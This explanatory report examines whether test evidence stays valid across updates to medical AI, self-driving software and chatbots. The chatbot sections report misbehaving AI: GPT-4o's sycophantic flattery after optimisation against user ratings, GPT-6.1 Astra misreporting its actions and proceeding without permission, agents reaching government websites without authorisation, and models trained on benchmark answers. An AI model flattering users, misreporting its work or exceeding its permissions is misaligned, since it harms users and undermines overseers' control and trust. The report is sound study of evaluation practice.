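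For a product that changes every 17 months, collecting a few hundred new diseased cases per update seems reasonable for a trustworthy test. If the company updated monthly, with a limit of three uses per case and 800 diseased cases per test, it would need about 3,200 new diseased cases a year. Finding them would take about 320,000 scans if one in 100 shows disease. Few companies could manage that, so a strict rule would mean fewer updates and a longer wait for patients to get improvements, but a loose rule would let companies release updates whose measured gains come partly from tuning to the test. Wu and colleagues list the cost of new data and labels as a barrier to retraining, along with computing and regulation.

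The FDA also asks companies to check the entire device after each change, which King & Spalding call a significant barrier for products that learn continuously, unless companies can automate the checks. Automation would bring medical software close to ordinary continuous deployment, and companies would be similarly tempted to reuse one test suite for every update.

### Advice, obligations and the position in late 2026

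Neither guidance document is binding. The FDA uses "should" for recommendations, and companies may take another approach if it satisfies the law. But they still need the agency's permission to sell most changed products, and reviewers examine testing closely. Carey reports in *FDA strikes down radiology AI 510(k) exemption arguments* that the FDA found it had, over several years, put on hold every application it eventually cleared in one category of computer-aided detection or diagnosis products. In each case, the reasons included problems with the performance tests or their results.

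A plan can also make a recommendation binding. If a company's authorised plan limits each test case to three uses, testing an update on a case for a fourth time departs from the plan, and the company may need to make a new submission. The FDA could therefore set firm limits on reuse without making a general rule, by insisting on them when it reviews plans.

The agency seems to regard plans as the right way to speed up updates. In April 2026 it refused Harrison.ai's petition to exempt some radiology AI from review before sale, and suggested that companies use plans to achieve some of the same aims. The detection guidance doesn't cover the types of product in the petition. The International Medical Device Regulators Forum has since finalised principles for other countries that want to adopt such plans, according to RAPS's *IMDRF details key principles for regulators to adopt PCCPs*.

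Broader rules for AI devices are unfinished. In October 2026 the FDA announced that it wanted, within 12 months, to finalise its January 2025 draft guidance on managing AI devices throughout their lifetime. It also planned to draft guidance on generative AI (Taylor, 2026, *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*). So far it has released only a discussion paper on generative AI, in August, to collect comments (FDA, 2026). In *Regulating a Moving Target*, Lenz (2026) counts 26 questions in the paper, including some on testing before sale and monitoring afterwards.

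Many generative AI products use a large model from an outside supplier, who may have trained it on public medical test questions before the company started work. A firewall inside the company can't prevent this problem, called contamination, in which a model's training data includes test questions or answers. The consultancy Innolitics writes in *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* that the FDA recognises this danger for public benchmarks in its paper. A company can log every use of its own test data, but it usually has no record of the data its supplier used to train the model.

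## Automated driving: safety evidence after each software release

Makers of automated cars can't replay road miles with each new software version the way a medical software company can reuse scans, because the new version would drive differently and the traffic around it would respond. Road miles are therefore evidence about the version that drove them, which developers may replace every few weeks. Fatal crashes are so rare that no version drives far enough in that time to show it is safe. Makers must either find a way to count earlier versions' miles or rely on simulated scenarios. They can rerun these scenarios after every change, but they can also tune their software to pass them.

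### The 275-million-mile calculation

In 2013, 1.09 people died on US roads for every 100 million miles driven. In *Driving to Safety* (2016), Kalra and Paddock of the think tank RAND calculated how far automated cars would have to drive without a death to show that their death rate was no higher.

If the chance of a death in any one mile is F, the chance of driving n miles without one is (1 − F)^n. The test needs to be long enough that cars with the human death rate would have only a 5% chance of completing it without a death:

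(1 − F)^n = 0.05

n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − F) ≈ 3.00 / 0.0000000109 ≈ 275 million miles

Automated cars with the same death rate as human drivers would have about a 5% chance of driving 275 million miles without a death. Cars with a higher death rate would have a smaller chance. A death-free record over this distance therefore gives 95% confidence that the cars' death rate is no higher than the human one. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need 12.5 years to cover the distance.

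This is the minimum, because it assumes no deaths. With one death, the same method requires about 435 million miles. If the cars' death rate is close to that of human drivers, measuring it to within 20% would take about 8.8 billion miles, over which about 96 deaths would be expected. Reported injuries are more common, at 77 per 100 million miles, so the equivalent minimum is 3.9 million miles without an injury.

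The formula treats every mile as equally dangerous and assumes that neither the cars nor the roads change. In December 2025, in the mailing-list discussion *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, the safety engineer Philip Koopman called the paper dated and pointed to later work on the limits of such calculations. Another member defended its main conclusion, that test driving can't show with any reasonable confidence that automated cars cause fewer deaths. The two positions are compatible because most of these limits make a reduction in deaths even harder to prove.

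### Starting again with each release

Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, reports about 271 million driverless miles in five US areas up to June 2026. That is almost exactly the RAND figure, but the miles are spread across many software versions. Waymo also counts fatal and serious-injury crashes together, so its total doesn't show whether any were fatal.

Waymo's fleet was driving over 4 million miles a week, according to an earlier Waymo update. If the company released new software every four weeks, each version would drive about 16 million miles. If no one died over that distance, the company could be 95% confident only that the version's death rate was below 18.7 per 100 million miles, or 17 times the human rate. A version exactly as safe as human drivers would have an 84% chance of driving that far without a death, and a version five times as deadly would have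 a 42% chance. The absence of deaths would therefore only double the odds that the version was as safe as human drivers rather than five times as deadly.

A company can learn more from serious-injury crashes. Waymo reports 95% fewer of them than average human drivers would have had over the same distance, or 55 fewer, which implies about 58 expected crashes and three actual ones. At those rates, a version no better than the human average would have only a 3% chance of driving 16 million miles without a serious-injury crash. The company can therefore gather fairly good evidence that each release has fewer of these crashes than human drivers. It is much harder to show that a release is no worse than earlier ones. A version with five times Waymo's average rate would have a 41% chance of driving those 16 million miles without a serious-injury crash, and it would be carrying passengers while the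 company gathered the evidence.

The comparison also covers limited conditions. Quartz (2026) reports analysts' caution that the cars drive only on urban roads the company has already mapped.

Companies that test with a human at the wheel can also count disengagements, when the human takes over from the software. Disengagements are far more common than crashes, and they usually decline as the software matures. But Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020) argue in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* that companies shouldn't use this trend to decide whether a car is safe. The latest update is the one that matters, and it may not be an improvement even if the average is falling. Test drivers may also become less alert as the software gets better. If regulators judged companies by their disengagements, companies would have a reason to reduce those instead of crashes.

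### How much earlier evidence counts

The strictest position is that no safety evidence from earlier software releases carries over to a new one. Standard statistical methods assume that the failure rate stays the same between the test and later use, so assessors normally treat any change to the system or its surroundings as invalidating the earlier record, according to Aghazadeh Chakherlou, Salako and Strigini (2022), in *Arguing safety of an improved autonomous vehicle from safe operation*. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) requires road tests of the same software version. It says that using data from earlier versions of machine-learning components is probably infeasible, because nobody can explain the models well enough.

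A full reset protects against overconfidence, but it penalises companies for releasing improvements. A company that wanted a long record would have to leave known faults unfixed while its cars accumulated miles. Delay may also lead to more deaths. RAND's *With Driverless Cars, How Safe Is Safe Enough?* (2016) points out that automated cars might improve faster if companies could put them on the road earlier.

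Other industries allow safety arguments based on similarity. European railways, for example, have long accepted the argument that a new system is "globally at least equivalent" to an old one. For cars, the most convincing similarity argument relies on a part that doesn't change, such as a simple safety monitor that brakes when an obstacle comes too close. If the monitor prevents nearly all accidents, replacing the main driving software might barely affect the accident rate.

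This argument's weakness is that a monitor's success depends on which mistakes it has to catch. Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini write in *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety from past safe operation* (2022) that nobody can estimate a monitor's effectiveness separately from the particular car. New driving software could make half as many mistakes as the old version and still cause more crashes, if the remaining mistakes were of a kind the monitor misses.

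A much bolder proposal, published by the US standards agency NIST, is to reuse test results from similar but less dangerous systems where direct tests would be too risky or expensive (Laplante, DeFranco and colleagues, 2024, *Proxy Validation and Verification for Critical AI Systems*). In the paper's example, a robot vacuum cleaner, a robot weed killer and a robot lawn mower stand in for a self-driving car in tests of obstacle avoidance. Developers would compare the systems' surroundings, purpose, behaviour, algorithms and development techniques, run tests to check that the systems are similar, and then try out misuse cases on the substitutes.

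Testing a vacuum cleaner could reveal a mistake in an algorithm it shares with a car, at very little risk. But the test provides almost no evidence about how often the car will crash, because a vacuum cleaner never has to avoid a cyclist while travelling at 40 miles per hour. The worked example gives the vacuum cleaner and the car the same score for human risk, nine out of nine, so the proposed scoring clearly needs work before anyone relies on it. Laplante and colleagues accept that a substitute won't cover everything, but they don't say how many road miles a well-matched one should replace.

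### Conservative Bayesian inference

Assessors can use Bayesian statistics to quantify the value of earlier evidence. An assessor starts with a prior, which assigns a probability to each possible failure rate, and updates it as test results come in. Few assessors can defend a complete prior, and when failures are rare, the result depends heavily on which prior they choose. Strigini, Bev Littlewood, Bishop and colleagues at City, University of London, have developed a method called conservative Bayesian inference. The assessor states only a few beliefs that the evidence supports, and the method finds the least favourable prior consistent with them.

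In an example from Zhao and colleagues, simulation and checks on the safety monitor make an assessor 90% confident, before road testing, that version A is at least 100 times safer than human drivers. The assessor wants to be 95% confident that it is at least as safe as human drivers. In the worst case, the remaining 10% of probability is that the car's death rate is just above the human rate, where it fails the requirement but is hardest to tell apart from a safe car.

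The odds that the car is safe enough start at 9 to 1 and have to reach 19 to 1. Over n death-free miles, the odds grow by a factor of e^((p − ε)n), where p is the human death rate and ε is one hundredth of it. The distance needed is

n = ln(19/9) / (p − ε) ≈ 0.747 / 0.0000000108 ≈ 69 million miles

This is a quarter of the RAND figure, and the reduction depends on the assessor's strong initial belief. An assessor who was only 10% confident at the start would need 476 million miles.

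Suppose version A has driven 69 million miles without a death and the company replaces it with version B. How many miles B still has to drive depends on how sure the assessor is that B is no worse than A.

| Confidence that B is no worse than A | Death-free miles B must drive | Time at 4 million miles a week |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0 | none |
| 99% | about 19 million | 5 weeks |
| 80% | about 170 million | 42 weeks |

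A doubt of 1% means B must drive many more miles, because it allows for a worst case in which A was almost perfect and the update made B slightly too dangerous. A's clean record fits this case very well, so only miles driven by B can provide evidence against it. With releases every four weeks, the company would replace B before it had driven the 19 million miles needed.

In the 80% case, B would surprisingly need more miles than A did, because the assessor had direct evidence for the strong belief about A but knows about B only through the comparison. An assessor with equally good direct evidence about B could assess it from scratch and would need only 69 million miles.

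Aghazadeh Chakherlou and colleagues get better results from a stronger assumption, which they call unconditional improvement. The assessor must be, for example, 99% confident that B is at least as safe as A, however safe A really is. The assumption is reasonable if B is the same car with an extra independent monitor that can only prevent accidents. With enough good experience of A, confidence in B can approach 99% before B has driven at all. A retrained neural network would rarely justify the assumption, because training that fixes one behaviour can disturb others.

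These results cover a single change, and the researchers leave long series of changes to later work. If each release independently had a 99% chance of being no worse than the one before, the chance that this held for all of 20 releases would be only 82%. Small losses permitted in each release could also add up, as they can in medical software.

The method doesn't specify a source for the 99%. In practice, much of it would have to come from regression tests and simulation run before release. If developers have tuned the software to those tests, the assessor will be too confident in B and will ask for too few miles.

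Bishop and colleagues apply the same approach to a more modest claim, that a fleet will probably have no accidents in the next few months. In one example, an assessor who is 80% confident in a very low accident rate wants a 90% chance of no accidents, so the fleet may drive up to three times as far as it has already driven safely. One car in the first month allows three in the second and nine in the third. If the company then stops expanding, the 13 car-months already driven allow those nine cars to drive for another 4.3 months.

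This is a sound basis for a gradual launch, but a single accident eliminates the confidence gained. For consumer cars, the calculation applies only between upgrades, unless the company can show convincingly that an upgrade hasn't reduced safety.

### Scenario suites

Simulation lets developers test each new version in the same dangerous situations within a few hours. Zhao and colleagues report that by 2020 Waymo had driven over 20 million automated miles on public roads and more than 10 billion in simulation. A set of simulated situations, called a scenario suite, is the driving equivalent of a regression suite and grows in a similar way, as developers turn road incidents into tests.

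To build a scenario from an incident, developers take the recorded positions and speeds of all road users involved and let the new software drive the simulated car. The recording soon stops being accurate, because if the new version brakes earlier, the driver behind would have reacted differently, so developers have to model the other road users too. They also have to decide what the right behaviour was. If the real car braked and nothing happened, the braking may have prevented a crash or may have been unnecessary. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, describe using simulation to decide such cases, though the answer then depends on the simulator. They also show that logs which record failures without their type can lead to dangerously optimistic conclusions, even when an assessor tries to use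 them cautiously.

Once an incident is in the suite, developers change the software until it passes that test. The earlier example of the fire truck and the school bus shows the danger of fixing only the recorded case. Even a fix aimed at the right problem can be too narrow. In late 2025 the school district in Austin, Texas, reported that Waymo cars were still illegally passing stopped school buses after a software update meant to prevent it.

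One defence is to vary each scenario. The parked vehicle can be a bus, an ambulance or a tow truck, and its distance, the light and the speed of the traffic can change from run to run. Another is to keep some scenarios hidden from the developers. Holding back whole families of incidents is better than holding back random variants, because a hidden variant is nearly the same as the ones developers have already seen.

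Hidden scenarios become weaker evidence with reuse if developers learn the results. Suppose a company wants 95% confidence that its software fails in fewer than 1% of situations of a certain kind. If it samples scenarios at random and requires the software to pass all of them, it needs about 300 for a single release. If it uses the same set for 13 releases and tells the developers each time whether the software passed, it needs about 1,200, by the reasoning used in ease.ml/ci. Running that many is practical in simulation, but 1% is a very high failure rate for a common situation, and halving the acceptable rate doubles the number of scenarios needed.

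Most test suites aren't random samples. Developers choose scenarios because they are difficult or because something went wrong, so a 99% pass rate can't be converted into a crash rate. Salako and Muhammad cite the argument that scenario testing needs a firmer statistical basis for deciding when to stop, how much risk remains and how far to trust the simulation.

The simulator can also change between releases. In *One Verdict Is Not Enough*, Huo, Wan and colleagues (2026) tested whether a "world model", an AI system that predicts how a scene will develop, could identify which of two videos was physically possible. Some developers use world models to simulate driving. The study used 506 tests, each under four settings. Changing only the code that ran and scored the tests moved 214 of them into a different result category, 114 to a worse one and 100 to a better one. Reported accuracy rose by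 2.6 points even though the number of correct answers fell from 228 to 226, because more tests ended in a tie and were excluded from the calculation. These weren't driving tests, but a team that updates its simulator and driving software together could similarly mistake an effect of the simulator for an effect of the software. As with a new test set, the team could separate the two effects by also running the previous software on the updated simulator.

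### Waymo's release decisions

*Waymo's Safety Methodologies and Safety Readiness Determinations* (2020) describes a readiness review before the company approves its software for the road. Waymo then monitors whether the cars meet the measures on which it based the approval, and says it acts quickly if they don't. Waymo (2023) lists reconstructions of fatal crashes, tests of collision avoidance, and road miles as safety evidence.

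Reconstructed crashes involving human drivers are good tests because they weren't chosen based on the software's failures. Once developers have tuned the software to these crashes, though, the reconstructions are useful mainly as regression tests.

Monitoring after release can reveal faults that the test scenarios missed, and it always uses new data. Waymo (2026) reported 94% fewer crashes causing serious or fatal injuries over more than 220 million miles up to March. This is strong evidence that the company's whole process, including reviews, updates and repairs, has produced safe cars so far. It is also evidence that the next release will be safe, to the extent that the process stays the same and the next change resembles earlier ones.

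### What standards and regulators require

UN Regulation 157, in force since 2021, covers systems that keep a car in its lane without the driver's constant attention. The European Union has a separate regulation, 2022/1426, for fully automated vehicles. *A Review of Conceptualizations of Safety and Risk in Current Automated Driving* (2025) reports that both define safety as the absence of unreasonable risk and use human driving as the baseline. The EU regulation ties its criteria to the conditions in which the system is meant to operate, but the UN regulation does not. This omission matters for software updates because an update that lets a car drive on new kinds of road also changes which human drivers it should match.

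Regulation 157 gives some protection against tuning to the test. The organisation that tests the car for the regulator chooses the exact parameters of each test, so the maker can't prepare for a single speed and distance. Makers must also monitor safety-related incidents in service and report critical ones. Regulation 156 requires them to check whether a software update affects anything the regulator approved, and to go back to the regulator if it does. The UN forum responsible for these rules set June 2026 as its target for adopting a broader regulation on automated driving. The UN approval rules don't apply in the United States, where Waymo drove all the miles in its safety figures.

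AMLAS, published by the University of York in 2021, is guidance for building a safety argument about a machine-learning component. It is stricter about independent test data than the driving rules are. Developers can use one dataset for training and another for their own tests, but a third, used for verification, is hidden from them so that they can't tailor the model to its examples. This separation works like the FDA's firewall and has the same limit.

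UL 4600, a voluntary US standard for automated vehicles, centres on the safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough, with evidence for each claim. It sets no required mileage. Bishop and colleagues explain that under UL 4600 the company updates the safety case with experience from the road, so it is no longer a fixed document. In August 2026, Salako and Muhammad still listed UL 4600 among the main standards, alongside international standards for component faults, the limits of sensors and algorithms, and AI in vehicles.

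Updating a safety case by hand is slow. *AssuranceOps*, a proposal from DNV, a Norwegian company that sells assurance services, warns that safety cases written late and maintained manually soon stop describing the system in use. DNV wants to connect safety cases to the release pipeline, so that each change triggers a check of which claims it affects, which tests the team has to repeat and which evidence the team can reuse. For a driving system, each item of evidence would need to be labelled with the software and simulator versions that produced it and the number of times developers had already seen results from the same scenarios.

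## The GPT-4o update of April 2025: release checks that missed a fault

A chatbot maker can gather evidence about a new version much faster than a carmaker can. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users in April 2025, and OpenAI needed only a weekend to discover that an update had made the chatbot excessively flattering. By then every user had the update, because none of the checks before release had stopped it.

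The fault was sycophancy, which means telling people what they want to hear. Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) report in *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* that the chatbot said one user's joke proposal for a cafe serving soggy cereal had potential. In potentially more harmful cases, the update fuelled users' anger and urged them to act on impulse, as OpenAI acknowledges in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).

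### How OpenAI made the update

The update changed GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model. OpenAI makes such updates partly through reinforcement learning. The model writes several responses to a prompt, reward signals score them, and training makes high-scoring responses more likely. The signals cover whether a response is correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like it. The weight given to each signal affects how the model behaves.

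For the April update, OpenAI added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of answers. It also changed how the model used memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but in an early assessment OpenAI said it believed that together they had weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company's first account, had blamed too much attention to short-term feedback.

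Engineers produced many candidate versions and kept the handful that scored highest on tests of intelligence and safety. They then ran A/B tests, giving some users a new version and comparing their reactions with those of other users. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that a version called HH inside the company was the clear winner.

### What each check showed

| Check | What it covered | Result for the April update |
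|---|---|---|
| Offline evaluations | Maths, coding, chat quality, personality and usefulness, on prepared datasets | Generally good |
| Expert spot checks, or "vibe checks" | How the model came across to experienced designers who talked with it | Some testers felt that something was slightly off |
| Safety evaluations | Mainly help for malicious users, plus answers on subjects such as suicide and health | HH was among the best-scoring candidates |
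| A/B tests | Ratings, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use | Users liked HH and were more likely to return daily |

OpenAI decided to release HH, a version of GPT-4o with good test results, even though some testers had doubts about it. A week later, the company said this was "the wrong call".

Accounts differ on how clear the warning was. OpenAI says nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy during hands-on testing, and some testers were more concerned about tone and style, by its account. But three employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had opened a chat channel to discuss sycophancy before the launch. If the employees are right, the lack of a formal test is a weaker excuse, because OpenAI could have asked the old and new versions a few hundred leading questions and compared the answers.

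### Three causes

The first cause was that no release test measured sycophancy. OpenAI's published rules for its models discouraged the behaviour, and its researchers were studying related problems such as emotional reliance, but that work wasn't yet part of the release process. A test was feasible, since the rival company Anthropic had built one in 2022. Test reuse didn't cause this gap, because the suite would have missed the fault even the first time anyone ran it.

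Using ratings as a reward signal was a different kind of mistake, optimisation against a measure. People sometimes give a thumbs-up to an answer because it agrees with them, so training on ratings can produce agreement instead of quality. The A/B test then measured the result by much the same standard. Its users and conversations were new, so the problem wasn't overfitting to particular test items, and another fresh sample would not have fixed it.

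A good A/B result may even have been evidence that the update had this fault. Suppose, using invented figures, that one candidate in ten is sycophantic, and that sycophantic candidates win 70% of A/B tests while balanced ones win 50%. A win then raises the chance that a candidate is sycophantic from 10% to about 13%. The same happens with any fault that makes users prefer the faulty version.

The third cause was OpenAI's decision to give the numbers more weight than the spot checks, in which testers had raised doubts about the update. How much weight those doubts deserved depends on how often testers have similar doubts about updates that turn out well. OpenAI did not report this in either of its accounts.

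### Claude's missing quality

Anthropic had a gap in its test coverage that did not come from optimising against a measure. In August 2025 users began to complain that its Claude models were giving worse answers. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues*, published that September, traces the complaints to three bugs in the systems that run the models.

One bug sent some requests for the Sonnet 4 model to servers configured for much longer inputs. It affected 0.8% of that model's requests at first, but a routine change to how Anthropic distributed requests among servers raised this to 16% in the worst hour. About 30% of people using Claude Code, the company's programming tool, had at least one message go to the wrong servers. Another bug occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into answers to English questions.

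An old workaround had hidden the third bug. Engineers added it in December 2024 because the software sometimes dropped the most likely next word. In August they rewrote that part of the code and removed the workaround, believing they had fixed the cause. Removing it exposed a deeper bug that appeared only with certain settings. Whether the bug appeared could also depend on which operations ran beforehand or whether debugging tools were on, so a regression test might well have passed despite the bug.

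Anthropic normally relies on benchmarks, safety evaluations and spot checks, and it tries changes on small canary groups first. These checks missed the problems users had noticed, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. Noise in a benchmark score can also hide small faults. Suppose a model answers 80% of 1,000 benchmark questions correctly, and a bug ruins 0.8% of its answers. The expected score falls by about 0.6 percentage points, half the standard error of 1.3 points. A bug that ruined 16% of answers would lower the score by about 13 points, but the company would see the drop only if it ran the benchmark on the live service while the bug was active.

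Anthropic responded by developing more sensitive evaluations and promising to run quality tests continuously on its live systems. It also added a check for unexpected characters to its release process.

Seven months later, the company had to explain another decline. In spring 2026, Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* attributed new complaints to three changes in its products:

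- On 4 March it reduced the default amount of reasoning to make Claude Code faster. Internal tests had shown only a slight loss of intelligence, but users disliked the trade and Anthropic reversed it on 7 April.
- On 26 March it tried to clear old reasoning once from sessions that had been idle for over an hour. A bug cleared it again on every later turn, which made Claude forgetful. The fix came on 10 April.
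- On 16 April it told the model to keep its final answers to 100 words or fewer unless a task needed more. Four days later it withdrew the instruction because coding quality had suffered.

The reasoning bug got past human and automated code reviews, unit tests, end-to-end tests and use by Anthropic's own staff. It appeared only in sessions that had gone stale, and two unrelated experiments helped hide it. The word limit passed several weeks of internal testing. When Anthropic later ran a broader set of evaluations, one of them showed a 3% drop. In that case a suitable test existed, but the company hadn't included it in the pre-release checks.

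The 2025 remedies didn't prevent this, though they mainly targeted a different layer of the system. The service through which other companies use Claude was unaffected in 2026. Anthropic has since promised to run broad evaluations for every change to Claude Code's standing instructions, and to have more staff use the exact version customers get. For changes that might make the model less intelligent, it also plans gradual rollouts and "soak periods", in which a change runs for a while before reaching more people.

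### Releasing in stages

A staged release continues testing during the launch. Instagram tried each change on a few machines first. An AI company can similarly release an update to a small group of canary users, then expand the release in steps or roll it back. This tests the update on questions that the company's developers have never seen.

OpenAI's April rollout was too quick to provide much protection. It started on Thursday 24 April 2025 and reached everyone on Friday. The company spent the next two days watching the results. Late on Sunday it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that accompany each conversation, to reduce the flattery. On Monday it began a rollback that took around 24 hours.

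If OpenAI had stopped at 1% of users for the weekend, about 5 million people would have had the flattering version instead of up to 500 million. The company might still have missed the fault, because the people in the A/B test had already used HH and liked it. But the complaints came from OpenAI's most vocal users, and a group of 5 million probably contains enough of them for the company to notice.

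Large companies can detect quite rare harms with A/B tests. OpenAI later estimated that 0.07% of users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. If an update raised that share by half, a test with about 112,000 users in each group would have an 80% chance of detecting the increase, assuming the company identified every case correctly. If its automated detector caught every case but also wrongly flagged 1% of other users, each group would need about 1.4 million users for the same chance of detection. That is less than 0.2% of the 800 million weekly users ChatGPT had by late 2025.

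But monitoring, like a test suite, can miss harms that a company doesn't look for. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that in early 2025 OpenAI's investigators looked for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation, but weren't yet searching conversations for signs of distress. Privacy rules also limit monitoring. Anthropic says its own privacy controls kept engineers from examining many of the conversations they needed to reproduce the bugs.

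Slow harms are harder to detect, even with more users. If a chatbot harms people only after two months of daily conversation, a two-week trial can't show it, however many people take part. Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT, of whom nine were hospitalized and three died. These cases don't show that HH was responsible, since it was available to everyone for only a few days, but some of the users were affected for weeks or months.

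Canary users also bear a risk they may not know about. OpenAI promised to sometimes add an "alpha" phase for volunteers, which is fairer. However, volunteers are likely to be enthusiasts, who may react to flattery differently from people who are lonely or unwell.

Rolling back helps only if the earlier version is sound. OpenAI returned to GG, a version from late March, although its chief executive, Sam Altman, had written that "the last couple of" updates were too sycophantic. Going back further would have lost improvements in maths, science and coding. Comparing HH with GG could show at most that HH was no worse than GG. The same limit applies when a medical company tests each update only against the previous one.

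### What changed at OpenAI

After the rollback, OpenAI said it would add sycophancy tests to its release process. It also promised to treat behaviour problems, such as deception and unreliability, as reasons to block a launch, even when the evidence was only qualitative and the A/B results looked good.

OpenAI published the first figures with GPT-5 in August 2025. The *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports that the main model scored 0.052 for sycophancy on a fixed set of messages, down from 0.145 for the latest GPT-4o. OpenAI had used a sycophancy score as a reward in training, so this result alone could mean only that the model had learned to do well on the test. But early A/B tests on real conversations showed a similar improvement, as sycophancy fell by 69% among free users and 75% among paying ones. *GPT-5s Are Alive*, a critical commentary, raises the concern that training of this kind will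 eventually make flattery harder to notice. Neither measurement would rule that out if OpenAI used similar automated scoring for both.

Outside tests give some support to the claim that GPT-5 was safer. Stanford psychiatrists working with the non-profit Common Sense Media found it better than GPT-4o at detecting mental health problems, though it still missed harmful patterns over long conversations. In October 2025 OpenAI updated the model again with help from more than 170 mental health experts. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* reports 65% to 80% fewer responses that fell short of the behaviour the company wanted, and introduces new tests, including one for emotional reliance.

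Such tests don't settle what to do when their results differ from live data. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026) reports that in August 2026 the new default model for paying users did worse than its predecessor in simulated conversations about self-harm. It broke OpenAI's safety policy in 9.9% of its messages, compared with 3.3% for its predecessor and 14.8% for the version before that, in May. These conversations are deliberately difficult, so the rates don't apply to ordinary use. OpenAI saw no increase in bad responses in an online experiment and released the model, promising to keep monitoring it.

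As in April 2025, good results from users outweighed a warning. But this time OpenAI had checked live conversations for the specific harm instead of relying on general approval, and it published the disagreement. It gave no figures for the online experiment, so outsiders can't judge whether it was large enough to show an increase. The same document has no section on sycophancy.

OpenAI can also test a candidate model on recent conversations without exposing anyone to it, using a method it calls Deployment Simulation. OpenAI removes an old model's answer from a real conversation, has the candidate write a new one, and checks it for bad behaviour. After release, it can compare the predicted rates of bad behaviour with the real ones. The test material stays current, unlike a fixed suite's, but the candidate only continues conversations that an older model helped to shape, so the test could miss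 a gradual slide into flattery over many turns.

The method also can't measure behaviour that occurs less than once in 200,000 messages, according to *OpenAI’s Deployment Simulation Extends Pre-Deployment Risk Assessment to Agentic Coding* (2026). If 500 million people each sent ten messages a week, a fault at that rate would still appear 25,000 times a week. Independent checks are also difficult because outside evaluators generally can't access private conversations, as OpenAI acknowledges.

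In September 2026 OpenAI scrapped the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, a sign that a model's behaviour can now block its launch. *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns* (Zeff, 2026) reports that Astra was more capable than earlier models but less honest about what it had done and more inclined to press ahead without permission. Public pressure may have contributed to the decision. *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026) reports that a week earlier OpenAI had paused training of its most advanced models, after disclosing that AI agents had accessed government websites without authorisation. Astra also did badly on alignment tests that OpenAI already had, whereas the only warning about the GPT-4o update in April 2025 came from testers' impressions.

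## SWE-bench Verified: the retirement of a public coding test

The flattering GPT-4o update reached users because OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy. The company did have a test for coding, SWE-bench Verified, which most of its rivals also used. OpenAI released it in August 2024 and stopped reporting scores on it in February 2026, after finding that many of its tasks were unfair and that models had been trained on some of the answers.

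### How the test works

The original SWE-bench, released in 2023, takes its tasks from 12 open-source Python projects on GitHub. Each task starts with an issue, such as a bug report, that the project's developers have already resolved. The model gets the text of the issue and the code from before the repair, and has to write a patch, which is a change to the code. The patch has to pass every test in two groups of unit tests. Tests in the first group fail on the old code and pass once the issue is fixed. The second group consists of regression tests, which pass both before and after the repair.

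The model can't see the tests while it works, but the issues, fixes and tests are all on GitHub, where anyone collecting training data can find them.

The projects' developers wrote these tests to check their own repairs, so the tests can reject a different repair that works equally well. In one task, the issue reports that a setting has no effect, but the tests require the program to display a warning with the exact wording the developers chose in a discussion that the model never sees. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) gives this as an example of why the original benchmark underestimated models.

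To remove such tasks, OpenAI had 93 software developers review 1,699 tasks from the benchmark. Three developers judged each task, and OpenAI dropped it if any of them found a serious flaw. This eliminated 68.3% of the tasks, and OpenAI chose the 500 for SWE-bench Verified from the rest. The reviewers estimated that 196 of these 500 would take an experienced engineer less than 15 minutes and that only 45 would take more than an hour.

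GPT-4o solved 33.2% of the new set, compared with 16% of the original. Some of the increase came from the new set having easier tasks, but scores also rose among tasks of similar difficulty, as expected if OpenAI had removed impossible tasks.

OpenAI wanted a better test partly for safety reasons, because it used SWE-bench to help judge whether a model had reached "Medium" risk for acting autonomously. In the same announcement, it warned that the internet text used to train models probably included some of the tasks.

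### The plateau

Scores rose quickly at first. CodingFleet, a software vendor, lists successive Claude models at 33.4%, 49.0%, 62.3% and 80.9%. But according to OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), the best score rose only from 74.9% to 80.9% in the six months before February 2026, a gain of 30 tasks out of 500. OpenAI wanted to know whether the models or the remaining tasks caused the slowdown.

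OpenAI ran its o3 model 64 times on the test and selected the 138 tasks (27.6%) that o3 didn't solve consistently. At least six experienced engineers examined each one, and another team checked every flaw they reported. The audit found serious flaws in 59.4% of these tasks.

| Flaw | Tasks | Share of the 138 |
|---|---|---|
| Tests demand one particular implementation | 49 | 35.5% |
| Tests check for features the task doesn't mention | 26 | 18.8% |
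| Other | 7 | 5.1% |
| Total | 82 | 59.4% |

For example, one set of tests looks for a function called `get_annotation`, which the task description never mentions. A patch that solves the problem without a function of that name fails immediately. Another task comes from a change in which the developers fixed three bugs at once. Its description covers only one of the bugs, but the tests check all three.

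The 59.4% figure applies only to tasks that were difficult for o3. The 82 flawed tasks are 16.4% of the whole test, so a model that fixed every issue but never guessed an unstated requirement would score 83.6%. The record of 80.9% was already close to that, so the plateau is poor evidence that models had stopped improving.

The audit was also better at finding tests that were too strict than ones that were too lenient. Models usually pass a test that accepts bad patches, so the task won't be among the ones OpenAI examined. The real number of flawed tasks is therefore probably higher than 82.

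### Answers in the training data

OpenAI first suspected contamination when its GPT-5.2 model solved 31 tasks that the company considered almost impossible. One task, from the Django project, required a new parameter called `edit_only`, which the task description didn't ask for. GPT-5.2's written reasoning included the correct guess that Django had added the parameter around version 4.1, although the code it had been given came from before the change.

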